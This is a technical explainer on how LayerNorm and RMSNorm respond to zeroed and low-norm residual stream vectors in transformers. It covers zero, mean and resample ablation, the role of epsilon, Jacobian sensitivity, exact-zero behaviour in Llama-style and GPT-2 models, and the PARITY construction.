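# How LayerNorm and RMSNorm respond to zero and low-norm residual stream vectors

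## The residual stream, the two normalizers and three ways of setting something to zero

Layer normalization (LayerNorm) and root mean square normalization (RMSNorm) are operations inside transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models. Each measures the size of a vector and divides the vector by it, so that the next layer always gets a vector of about the same size. This causes no trouble for most inputs, but dividing a very small vector by its size magnifies it, and a vector of exact zeros has a size of zero, which can't be a divisor. Models rarely produce such vectors on their own, but researchers who study how models work routinely set parts of them to zero. When a model then breaks, they have to check carefully whether the missing part mattered or the division caused the failure.

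### The stream and what reads from it

A language model cuts its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector of d numbers, the token's embedding. In GPT-2 small d is 768, in Llama-3-8B it is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers: an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Neither sublayer replaces the vector. It computes an output and adds it on. The running total at a token position is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of the original embedding and the output of every previous layer. In their vocabulary a layer "reads" from the stream and "writes" to it, and a write is the vector that one component adds. After n sublayers the stream at one position is

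h = e + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

with e the embedding and each w a write. An attention layer's write splits further into one write per attention head, because the heads work in parallel and their outputs simply add.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The score between two positions is the dot product of one's query with the other's key, divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values, mapped back to d coordinates. The weights depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Without bias terms, doubling every vector that enters a head multiplies the scores by four, which can turn a fairly even spread of attention into nearly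 all the weight on one token. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

Since attention and MLPs are this sensitive to the size of their input, something has to control it. In the pre-norm design each sublayer F reads a normalized copy of the stream:

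h ← h + F(Norm(h))

In a pre-norm transformer, the stream stays unnormalized until a final normalizer just before the logits. The original transformer used post-norm, Norm(h + F(h)), which normalizes the stream after every addition. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* and showed that pre-norm gives well-behaved gradients at the start of training, which let their models train without learning-rate warm-up. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) calls pre-norm a prevalent choice and associates post-norm with early architectures. Some recent models also normalize each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream. This is called post-sublayer norm, and it differs from post-norm in that it doesn't normalize the stream itself.

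### What the two normalizers compute

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two. With the small constant that implementations add, it reads

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates of x, and σ is their standard deviation around that mean, the spread. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the subtraction of the mean:

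RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(RMS(x)² + ε), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d. RMSNorm normally has no β. The denominator is the scale, S, which is the same for all d coordinates.

The main formulas in both papers omit epsilon (ε). Implementations add it to prevent division by zero, and its value is conventional. In PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, LayerNorm's default ε is 10⁻⁵. For the usual number formats, RMSNorm's default is the rounding precision of 32-bit arithmetic, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. So the ε in a LayerNorm model and an RMSNorm model can differ by a factor of more than eighty even when both use PyTorch's defaults.

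The vector x = (4, 2, 0, 2) shows what each normalizer removes if we ignore ε, γ and β. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is √2, so LayerNorm returns (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). Its RMS is √6, so RMSNorm returns (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). Both results have length 2, the square root of the dimension. Multiplying x by ten changes neither result. Adding ten to every coordinate changes RMSNorm's result but not LayerNorm's.

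Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) describe this geometrically in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. LayerNorm removes the component of x along the vector (1, 1, …, 1), then scales what remains to length √d. RMSNorm does only the scaling, so the two agree exactly when the mean of x is zero. In practice the difference is slight, because there is usually little to remove. Gupta et al. ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, and the average angle between the stream and (1, 1, …, 1) was within about a degree of 90 in six of them. The exception was GPT-2 XL, at 101 degrees. But a vector that a researcher has edited by hand need not have a mean near zero, and then it matters which normalizer the model has.

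Up to ε, neither normalizer passes on the overall size of its input. A pre-norm stream tends to grow with depth because every sublayer adds to it, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the running sum by the square root of the number of sublayers so far. The sublayers still receive practically the same input, because the normalizers remove the change in scale. They do pass on the input's direction, which depends on how large each write is relative to the others.

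### One scale for every write

This has a consequence for anyone who removes a write. With RMSNorm as the final normalizer, the logit of a token t is

logit(t) = Σᵢ uₜ · (γ ⊙ wᵢ) / S

where uₜ is that token's row in the output matrix and the sum runs over all the writes, the embedding included. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) sets the logits out in this way. Each term is one component's direct effect on the logit, meaning the part that does not pass through any later component. The terms look independent of one another, and apart from S they are. S depends on the whole stream.

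Suppose a stream has two perpendicular parts, a write with RMS 4 and everything else with RMS 3. The squares of perpendicular vectors add, so the stream has RMS 5. Zeroing the write reduces S from 5 to 3, which makes every remaining contribution grow by two thirds. If the write had instead pointed against the rest and cancelled part of it, removing it would lengthen the stream and shrink the other contributions. This rescaling happens at every normalizer between the edit and the output, and the rescaled mixture goes into attention and MLPs, which respond nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues folded most of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights in their analysis, but they could not fold in the rescaling, which they treat as a variable reweighting of all the paths through the normalizer.

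*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports this effect in Pythia-160M, a small open model, after zeroing a head in the last attention layer. The last attention layer and the last MLP read the same residual stream in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm can respond to the missing head. In some cases, zeroing the head further increased the logit difference that the head had been pushing up.

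### Ablation, and what to write in place of a component

Ablation is removing a component of a model to see what happens. Researchers use it to find which parts of the model a behaviour depends on and to test explanations of that behaviour. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) review the second use in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. In this use, researchers propose a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly carries out a task, then ablate everything outside it and check whether the model can still do the task.

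The trouble is that a component cannot just be absent. Later layers will read the stream whatever happens, and as Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to write something there. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the usual options:

- Zero ablation writes a vector of zeros.
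- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation writes the output that the component gave on a different, randomly chosen input.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all replace a component's output with a vector that carries no information about the current input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments but acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary point, since there is no reason to expect a component's output to be zero by default. According to Miller and colleagues, mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the dataset and delete only what varies. Mean ablation usually still shrinks the output, though less than zeroing does, because the varying parts of the vectors partly cancel when averaged. Resampling keeps a typical length but brings in content from another text.

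How much this choice matters depends on the experiment. Oskin tested it on a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Ablating the components he had traced back from a prediction changed that prediction at similar rates with zeros (81% of cases), means (74%) and resampled values (75%). When he instead kept those components and replaced all the others, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Oskin explains zeroing's milder effect here by arguing that most of what a model writes at a position counts against the token it ends up predicting, so zeroing the other components removes much of what opposes the prediction. Zeroing is harsher in other experiments. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), the researchers had to keep more components under zero ablation than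 under mean ablation for their reduced model to work. Their intuition is that zeroing a component with no role in the task can still give later components that do have a role inputs outside their usual range.

### Three things that "zeroing" can mean

Reports of zeroing experiments do not all describe the same operation, and the differences matter a good deal for the normalizer.

The most drastic of the three operations sets the whole residual vector at a position to zero. This removes the embedding and everything written so far, so the next normalizer receives exact zeros. Later sublayers still run and add their outputs to the stream. Only this operation guarantees that a normalizer's input is zero.

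Zeroing one component's write, which is ordinary zero ablation, removes one term from the sum. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with two sublayers each, so the stream at the top of the model is a sum of 65 terms, including the embedding, and 64 remain after the ablation. The result will seldom be near zero, but it can be where one write makes up most of the stream. In the limiting case, at the very bottom of the model, the embedding is the only term, so zeroing it zeroes the stream.

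A third kind of experiment sets only a few coordinates of the stream to zero, which removes every write's contribution to those coordinates. The usual targets are massive activations, single coordinates thousands of times larger than the median. Suppose one coordinate out of 4,096 has the value 2,000 and all the others have size 1. The RMS of this vector is about 31. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the RMS to 1, which is still hundreds of times √ε at LayerNorm's default setting, so ε has almost no effect. Yet after RMSNorm every other coordinate is about 31 times larger than before, because the output has a fixed length and the large coordinate had accounted for nearly all of it.

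So in most experiments described as zeroing, the normalizer receives a vector with a norm well above zero, but with a different scale and direction from the one the model would have produced.

### Lost content or mechanical failure

If zeroing an early MLP makes a model produce gibberish, there are two possible explanations. One is lost content: the MLP had written something that later layers needed, such as which of several meanings a word has in this sentence. Any replacement without that information would do the same harm. The other is mechanical failure. The MLP's write was large, so removing it lowered the normalizer's scale, and every later sublayer received the remaining writes enlarged and in proportions that never occurred in training. In this case the damage comes from the size or shape of the altered vector, and a replacement with the right size and direction would have prevented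 it, even if it carried no information about the sentence. Both can happen in the same run, and the gibberish looks the same either way.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A component might be useful only because it writes a vector with a large norm, which makes the normalizer scale down what every other component contributes. Removing it takes away something the model relied on, but if the vector was the same for every input, it carried no information about the input, and the failure is mechanical.

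Li and Janson draw a closely related distinction between two ways that replacing a component's output can do harm. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing causes later layers to treat the input as a different one or puts them in a state that no training input caused. To separate the two, they replace the output with the constant vector that does the least damage, which they call optimal ablation. No constant carries information about the input, so any extra damage from using zeros or means must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences where the model has to name the correct one of two people. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

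On this one task, then, nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation effect comes from something other than lost information. It would be wrong to attribute all of that to the normalizer, because spoofing is a broader category. Even at an ordinary scale, a zero can give a later layer a false signal if that layer uses a low value in some direction as information. The same failure could occur in a model with no normalizers.

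## What the formulas imply at zero and near zero

What a normalizer does to a small vector depends on how the vector's size compares with √ε. Let r be the size that the normalizer measures, which is the RMS for RMSNorm and the spread for LayerNorm. The scale is then S = √(r² + ε), and before the gain and bias the output has an RMS of

r / S = r / √(r² + ε)

A result of 1 means full size, a vector of length √d, and practically every ordinary input gives it. The fraction drops only when r gets close to √ε:

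| Input size r | Output as a fraction of full size | r if ε = 10⁻⁵ | r if ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10√ε | 0.995 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| √ε | 0.707 | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |
| √ε/10 | 0.0995 | 0.00032 | 0.00010 |

### Above and below √ε

The threshold √ε is 0.0032 or 0.001 for the two values of ε in the table, and about 0.00035 with PyTorch's default for RMSNorm. A vector can be tiny for a residual stream and still be above all three thresholds.

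Suppose a residual stream vector has RMS 2, nearly all of it from one write, and the other writes add a perpendicular remainder with RMS 0.01. In the intact model, the normalizer divides by 2, so the remainder has RMS 0.005 in an output with RMS 1. If a researcher zeroes the large write, the divisor falls to 0.0105 with ε = 10⁻⁵, and the normalized remainder has RMS 0.95, about 190 times larger than before. The next layer then gets an input of nearly the usual length that consists entirely of this remainder.

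If the leftovers instead have an RMS of only 0.0003, they come out at 9% of full size when ε is 10⁻⁵, 29% when it is 10⁻⁶ and 66% with PyTorch's RMSNorm default. The same edit to the same weights therefore has quite different results depending on ε. As r goes to zero, the output approaches β in LayerNorm and 0 in RMSNorm.

A small vector above √ε comes out at full size, with its leftovers enlarged. Below √ε, the output shrinks relative to full size because the divisor stops shrinking along with the vector. Even so, leftovers that come out at 9% of full size are about 630 times larger than they were in the intact model, since the normalizer now divides them by roughly 0.003 instead of 2.

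A side effect of ε is that the normalizer no longer erases size completely. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) proves that for any ε above zero the output's length rises strictly with the input's length, so two centred vectors with the same direction and different sizes never give the same normalized vector. Liang (2026), in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, writes out the inverse for RMSNorm. With ε added to the mean square, as here, and a gain of 1, it is

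x = y · √(ε / (1 − q²))

where y is the output and q its size as a fraction of full size. On paper, then, RMSNorm loses nothing. In practice a stream with RMS 1 and one with RMS 10 give outputs whose sizes differ by five parts in a million at ε = 10⁻⁵, much less than the rounding step of the 16-bit number formats that models usually run in. Later layers can make use of the size only when r is within reach of √ε.

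### Why there is no direction at zero

Without ε, the output depends on x only through x/‖x‖ (with x centred first in LayerNorm). In two dimensions, as t shrinks to zero from above, this ratio stays at (1, 0) along the points (t, 0), at (0, 1) along (0, t), and at (−1, 0) along (−t, 0). Every unit vector is the limit along some path to zero, so the ratio has no single limit there, and no value assigned at zero would make the function continuous.

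Theoretical papers either assign an output to this case by convention or exclude it. Gupta and colleagues assume a nonzero spread in their geometric account and set the standardized output to zero when the spread is zero. This matches what real implementations return, but zero is not a limit of the formula without ε, because inputs with arbitrarily small nonzero spread still give outputs of length √d. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026), a theoretical study of how transformers represent counts, sets ε to 0 and requires the normalization to be defined on every input to which the model applies it.

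With ε, the jump at zero becomes a steep slope. If a vector moves in a straight line through zero, from r = 10√ε on one side to r = 10√ε on the other, the output goes from 0.995 of full size in one direction to 0.995 of full size in the opposite direction. At ε = 10⁻⁵, this reversal takes a change of RMS 0.063, which is about 3% of a stream with RMS 2. The output barely changes along the line outside that stretch. Adding ε therefore gives the output a value and a finite slope at zero, but no direction there, because the input has none.

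When a stream gets close to zero because two large writes nearly cancel, the direction of the remainder depends on small differences between the writes, including rounding errors. If the remainder is above √ε, the normalizer enlarges it to full size whatever it consists of. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) analyses rounding errors separately for the epsilon-dominated regime.

LayerNorm has trouble with long vectors whose coordinates are nearly equal, as well as with vectors near the origin. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example [100, 100, 100]. All its coordinates equal their mean, so its spread is zero and LayerNorm returns β, as it would for [0, 0, 0]. If the coordinates instead vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 0.001, LayerNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ subtracts the mean and scales the variation to a standard deviation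 of about 0.3 instead of 1 (before the gain). RMSNorm returns values very close to 1 (before the gain), with almost no variation.

The square of the RMS equals the square of the mean plus the square of the spread. An input that is epsilon-dominated in RMSNorm is therefore epsilon-dominated in LayerNorm too if ε is the same, but not the other way round. Someone who replaces a vector with the average of its own coordinates, repeated d times, has in effect zeroed the input of a LayerNorm. (This is not mean ablation, which averages over inputs.)

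### How strongly the output reacts

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input. If the input changes by a small vector δ, the output changes by approximately Jδ. For LayerNorm, Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, writes it as

J = (1/S) · Diag(γ) · (I − 11ᵀ/d − x̂x̂ᵀ/d), with x̂ = (x − μ1)/S

Here I is the identity matrix, 1 is the vector of all ones, and Diag(γ) multiplies each coordinate by its gain. RMSNorm's Jacobian has no 11ᵀ/d term, and its x̂ is x/S.

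Leave the gain aside for a moment. A change perpendicular to x (and, in LayerNorm, to the vector of ones) comes out multiplied by 1/S. In LayerNorm a change along the vector of ones has no effect. A change along x itself, which makes the vector longer or shorter without turning it, comes out multiplied by 1/S and then by a further factor. Since x̂ has squared length d · r²/S², that radial factor is

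1 − r²/S² = ε/S²

The radial factor is about 0.01 at r = 10√ε, 0.5 at r = √ε and 0.99 at r = √ε/10. For a stream with RMS 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, it is 0.00001, so the normalizer's output barely depends on the stream's size.

The largest factor by which the normalizer can multiply any small change is at most ‖γ‖∞/S, where ‖γ‖∞ is the largest gain in absolute value. S can't go below √ε, so the ceiling is ‖γ‖∞/√ε, and it applies at zero. This is about 316 times the largest gain for ε = 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 times for ε = 10⁻⁶. With PyTorch's RMSNorm default it is about 2,900 times. (Liang's version of the ceiling has an extra √d because he adds ε to the squared length of the vector instead of its mean square.)

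As a normalizer's output grows, its sensitivity falls. Expressed as fractions of their maxima, the two are r/S and √ε/S, whose squares sum to 1. At zero, the output is smallest and the sensitivity is greatest. When r is well above √ε, ε has little effect, and halving the input roughly doubles the Jacobian. Buehlmaier proves this inverse relation for any scale-invariant normalizer, and his measurements on small models follow it.

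Interpretability researchers often replace a nonlinear layer with a linear approximation based on its gradient. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) do this to trace which directions in the stream push a chosen output up or down, and they caution that LayerNorm's gradient can't be treated as constant across inputs of different norms. Differentiating through LayerNorm barely changed the directions themselves, however, and the lowest cosine similarity between vectors computed with and without this step was 0.998. Dunefsky and Cohan also prove a theorem that makes this plausible in high dimensions, but they state it without ε, so it covers only inputs with a nonzero spread.

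The gradient at an ordinary stream vector x greatly underestimates how much the normalizer's output would change if x were set to zero. The gradient estimate of that change is −Jx. Because of the radial factor, this is only ε/S² of the true change, or one part in 100,000 for a stream with RMS 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵.

The gradient estimate makes a milder version of this error when a single write is removed. In the earlier example of a stream with perpendicular parts of RMS 4 and 3, the estimate for removing the larger part takes away only 36% of that part's contribution to the normalized output. It predicts that the smaller part's contribution grows by 64%, close to the actual two thirds. Both calculations use only the Jacobian and were not checked on a model. They suggest running the ablation itself wherever the component is a large part of the stream.

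### Theorems that stay away from zero

Many proofs about neural networks need a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that two outputs never differ by more than L times the difference between the inputs. A normalizer without ε has no such constant, because the vectors tv and −tv get arbitrarily close as t shrinks to zero, while their outputs stay 2√d apart (for LayerNorm, assume v has mean zero). *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) shows that no coordinate of a standardized vector can exceed √d, but this bound doesn't prevent the output from jumping at zero.

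Some analyses assume that inputs never reach the jump. *ModHiFi* (2025), which proposes a method for finding the network components that matter most to a network's predictions, treats normalizers as Lipschitz with constant 1/r only on inputs whose length is at least some r > 0. The researchers acknowledge that this lower bound isn't guaranteed for every possible input, but report that it holds in the trained networks they checked. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies when adding a block to a trained network provably lowers its error on new data. Its main set of assumptions includes a minimum distance from zero for every vector that enters a normalizer.

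Such an assumption is reasonable for a network running as trained, but not for one in which somebody has set a vector to zero. A theorem that relies on the assumption therefore doesn't apply to that run.

The alternative is to use ε. Cheng and colleagues offer it as a substitute for their minimum distance. *Hista and Numca* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, derives the constant ‖γ‖∞/√ε for RMSNorm, and Emadi derives the same one for LayerNorm. These bounds hold for every input, zero included, but they are extremely loose. Emadi's bound for a whole pre-norm layer is

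(1 + L_norm · L_attention) · (1 + L_norm · L_MLP)

where each L is the Lipschitz constant of one part. If the attention layer and the MLP each have a constant of 1 and the largest gain is 1, then at ε = 10⁻⁵ the bound is about 100,000 for a single layer. At a stream RMS of 1, where the normalizer multiplies changes by about 1, the same expression gives 4. The large number describes a layer whose normalizers both receive nearly zero vectors, which is hardly ever the case in normal operation but can be the case after an ablation.

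### An exact zero in a Llama-style model

For some architectures, the formulas determine what a model does when one of its residual stream vectors is exactly zero, so no experiment is needed. The derivation below covers Llama-style models first, then GPT-2.

A model built like Llama uses pre-norm with RMSNorm and has no bias terms. Its rotary position encoding rotates queries and keys by a position-dependent angle instead of adding a position vector to the stream. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Suppose the embedding at the first position is zero.

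The first RMSNorm computes γ ⊙ 0/√ε, which is zero. The query, key and value are this vector multiplied by matrices, so they are zero as well, and rotating a zero vector leaves it zero. The first position has only itself to attend to, so its attention weight is 1 whatever the logit. The head's output is then its own value, zero, and so the attention layer writes zero. The MLP reads another zero vector. In Llama it computes

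W_down (SiLU(W_gate z) ⊙ W_up z)

where z is the normalized input and SiLU is a smooth activation function with SiLU(0) = 0. The result is zero again. Nothing has changed by the second layer, so the same steps repeat all the way up. The final normalizer returns zero and every logit is zero.

When all the logits are equal, the model assigns probability 1/V to each of the V tokens in its vocabulary, and its loss on the next token is ln V. This is 10.37 for Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 11.76 for Llama-3's 128,256.

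A Llama-style model whose output has faded to near zero has an average loss no higher than about ln V, because its predictions are nearly uniform over the vocabulary. An average loss well above ln V means that the logits are far from zero and favour the wrong tokens, so the vector that produces them must be substantial in size. This suggests that normalization has scaled up a small leftover vector rather than that the output has faded.

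The derivation requires a positive ε and an embedding of exactly zero. With ε = 0, the first normalizer would compute 0/0, which produces NaN ("not a number"), and the NaN would spread to every later position that attends to this one. If the embedding has an RMS of 0.001 instead of zero, then at ε = 10⁻⁶ it enters the first attention layer at 71% of full size, and the model's behavior from there depends only on its weights.

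The zero vector also affects attention at later positions. Its key is zero, so its logit is exactly 0 for any query. Softmax turns that logit into a positive weight whose size depends on the other logits. If ten other tokens have logits of −5, the zeroed position gets 94% of the attention. If they all have logits of +5, it gets less than 0.1%. Its value is also zero, so any attention it receives shrinks the head's output. In trained models the first position often serves as an attention sink, so replacing its logit with 0 can change how much attention every later token gives to the rest of the text.

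Zeroing the embedding at a later position has a different result because that position can attend to earlier ones. Its query is zero, so its attention logits are all 0 and softmax weights every visible token equally. At position t, each head outputs the average of the values at positions 1 to t, where the value at t is zero. The attention layer writes this average to the stream, which is then no longer zero.

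An average of many different vectors is usually short. A hundred value vectors of equal length pointing in unrelated directions average out to about a tenth of that length. But unless the result is below √ε, the normalizer before the MLP scales it up to nearly full size. So at a later position, the exact zero lasts for one attention layer, and then the model continues with an enlarged, undifferentiated mix of the preceding text that lacks the current token. The damage comes partly from losing that token's content and partly from attention being uniform in every head of the first layer.

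### The same zero in GPT-2

GPT-2 has biases in both its LayerNorm (β) and its linear maps, and it adds a learned position vector to each token embedding. To get a zero residual stream, a researcher has to zero both the embedding and the position vector.

When the residual stream vector at a position is zero, LayerNorm returns β. The query, key and value at that position are Wβ + b, each with its own matrix W and bias b, and are generally nonzero. At the first position, the attention layer adds a fixed vector computed from β and its weights. The MLP receives that vector after another LayerNorm and adds a second fixed vector, and later layers continue in the same way. The final logits at that position are the same for every text but not all equal. GPT-2 therefore predicts a fixed, non-uniform distribution, while a Llama-style model gives every token equal probability. GPT-2's loss depends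 on how much probability its fixed distribution gives the actual next token.

Attention at later positions isn't uniform either. The query is a nonzero constant, so some keys still get higher logits than others, but the query doesn't depend on the token at its own position. The key is also constant, and its logits with other tokens' queries vary from token to token.

LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so adding the same number to every coordinate of a position's vector leaves the output of a whole pre-norm block unchanged, as Buehlmaier proves. GPT-2's final normalizer then removes the shift before the logits. A stream vector of all 100s therefore gives exactly the same logits in GPT-2 as a vector of zeros, ignoring rounding. In a Llama-style model, the all-100s vector is an ordinary large input with a definite direction.

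So the same zeroed-vector experiment has different baselines on GPT-2 and Llama, and the results may differ because of the bias terms alone.

### A case where the enlargement helps

LayerNorm complicates some proofs about which functions a transformer can compute and is essential to others, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of constructions from this field. The best-known proof that needs LayerNorm relies on the same behaviour that causes trouble after an ablation.

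Attention computes averages, so each symbol has less influence as the input gets longer. Hahn proved in 2020 that if a transformer's layers are Lipschitz, changing a single symbol in an input of length n changes the output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n. This makes it difficult for such a transformer to solve PARITY, the task of telling whether a string of bits has an odd number of 1s, because flipping any bit flips the answer. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless constructed a transformer by hand that gets PARITY right at every length.

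Their first attention layer averages over the whole string and so obtains k/n, where k is the number of 1s. At each position i, the MLP then computes

(max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)) / n

which is 1/n at the position where i = k and zero everywhere else. The second attention layer has to find out whether that position is odd or even. One head leans towards odd positions and another towards even ones, and the model subtracts the second head's result from the first's. For even n the difference is

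s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign if k is odd and a minus sign if it is even. The constant c sets how strongly the heads lean. The sign is always right, but the number is minute. With c = 1 and n = 100, s is 0.00015, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50004. As n grows the cross-entropy approaches 1 bit, which is what a coin toss would get.

Chiang and Cholak use LayerNorm to fix this. They first have the network store the negative of every value alongside the value itself, so the mean is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing. They then add a layer that cancels all but two coordinates, leaving (s, −s, 0, …, 0), which has standard deviation |s|·√(2/d). With ε = 0, LayerNorm divides by this and returns sign(s)·(√(d/2), −√(d/2), 0, …, 0) for any nonzero s, however small. The output layer can multiply this by any constant, so the cross-entropy can be made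 arbitrarily low at every length. LayerNorm enlarges whatever remains after an ablation in the same way, but in this construction only the answer remains.

This depends on ε being zero, however. Chiang and Cholak point out that real implementations always use a positive ε, which makes LayerNorm Lipschitz again, so Hahn's result applies. They tested their constructions on 1,000 random strings at each length. With ε = 0, the cross-entropy didn't depend on length. With a positive ε, it was lower than without LayerNorm but still rose towards 1 bit as the strings got longer. It rises because the output fades once the spread falls below √ε. For the 18 coordinates of the doubled construction and ε = 10⁻⁵, a rough estimate from the formula for s suggests that this happens when the string is longer than about ten to twenty symbols.

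Chiang and Cholak tried many training settings but never got a transformer to learn PARITY. When they started from their own solution, with ε = 0, and varied the single weight that computes k/n, the loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would have had great difficulty returning to the solution.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) shows that this fragility extends beyond one construction. The paper defines a quantity called the blowup, calculated by adding 1 to the largest value of 1/S at each layer and multiplying the results across layers. A transformer whose answer depends on many input bits at once needs either large weights or a large blowup, and for PARITY with fixed weights, the blowup must grow with the input length. But a model that relies on dividing by very small numbers is also sensitive to its own weights, because a slight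 change in the weights changes the divisor. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on PARITY with 25-bit strings, the successful runs showed a small, abrupt rise in blowup as they learned the task. For the other functions they tried, which depend less on individual bits, sensitivity to the weights was far lower and increased little with length.

A positive ε caps the blowup at (1 + 1/√ε)ᴸ for L layers, which is about 100,000 for two layers at ε = 10⁻⁵. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) conclude from this cap that no fixed transformer with ε > 0 can compute any non-constant yes-or-no function of a bit string at all lengths while keeping a minimum margin of confidence. This includes even FIRST, the task of reporting the first bit. The result concerns unlimited length, so it doesn't rule out good performance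 on the lengths used in practice.

Chiang and Cholak avoid the problem for FIRST, without relying on small divisors, by multiplying the attention logits by log n. Attention to the first symbol then no longer shrinks as the string grows. In their construction the signal stays above 1/4 at every length, far above √ε, so a positive ε does no harm. Transformers they trained this way on short strings, some of only ten symbols, got the first bit right on strings of 1,000.

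## How close trained models come to zero, and what is measured there

How much this matters in a trained language model depends on how large its vectors are compared with √ε, which changes with depth. Token embeddings are often only a few times larger than √ε and sometimes smaller, while a typical vector in the middle of the network is dozens of times larger.

### The ε that released models use

A released model's configuration file sets its ε, usually to 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶. GPT-2 and Llama 3 use 10⁻⁵ (Hasgeek's *Decoding Llama3* walks through Llama 3's source code). Qwen3 and OLMo 2 use 10⁻⁶, which is also the default in Modular's *GemmaRMSNorm*, an implementation of the normalizer in Google's Gemma models.

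Many papers report a vector's length instead of its RMS. The length at which the RMS equals √ε is √(εd), so it depends on the model's width as well:

| Model | Normalizer | d | ε | √ε | √(εd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | 768 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0032 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.064 |
| Gemma 3 12B | RMSNorm | 3,840 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.062 |
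| OLMo 2 7B | RMSNorm | 4,096 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0010 | 0.064 |

OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output instead of its input, so its embeddings enter the first attention layer unnormalized.

If code leaves RMSNorm's ε unset, PyTorch usually uses the 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ given earlier, but for 64-bit inputs it uses the machine epsilon of 64-bit arithmetic, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rerunning an experiment in 64 bits to reduce rounding error may therefore also lower √ε from 0.00035 to 0.000000015.

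An earlier version of the PyTorch documentation gave a different default for ε, the precision of the input's format. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which many models run, this is 0.0078, so √ε would be 0.088. A vector with RMS 0.016, an ordinary size for a token embedding, would then come out at 18% of full size.

### From the embedding to the last layer

The stream is usually smallest at the start, when it consists only of the token's embedding. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of open models in 291 repositories and reported that an ordinary embedding has a length near 1. In 4,096 dimensions, a length of 1 gives an RMS of 0.016, which is about five times √ε if ε is 10⁻⁵. By the formula, the first normalizer then scales the vector to 98% of full size, or to 99.8% if ε is 10⁻⁶.

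Some models have shorter embeddings, including OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 2,048 dimensions and an ε of 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues looked up the embeddings of the tokens that occur in a 364-million-token sample of its training data and found lengths between 0.11 and 0.60. By the formula, the first normalizer outputs the shortest of these at 61% of full size and the longest at 97%. So ε noticeably shrinks the input to OLMoE's first attention layer for some ordinary tokens, and the weights have adapted to this during training.

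Changing ε after training can therefore make a model worse. The first Llama models used an ε of 10⁻⁶, and a popular program for running them on personal computers hard-coded that value. Llama 2 came with an ε of 10⁻⁵, but the program kept using 10⁻⁶, which made Llama 2 measurably worse at predicting text until developers corrected the value. The episode doesn't show which layers were responsible, but the earliest are the most likely, since vectors in deeper layers are too large for the change to matter.

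The residual stream starts to grow as soon as sublayers add to it. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in an untrained model with weights drawn at the standard scale, the layers' outputs sum to a vector roughly √d times as long as the embedding, or about 45 times as long for 2,048 dimensions.

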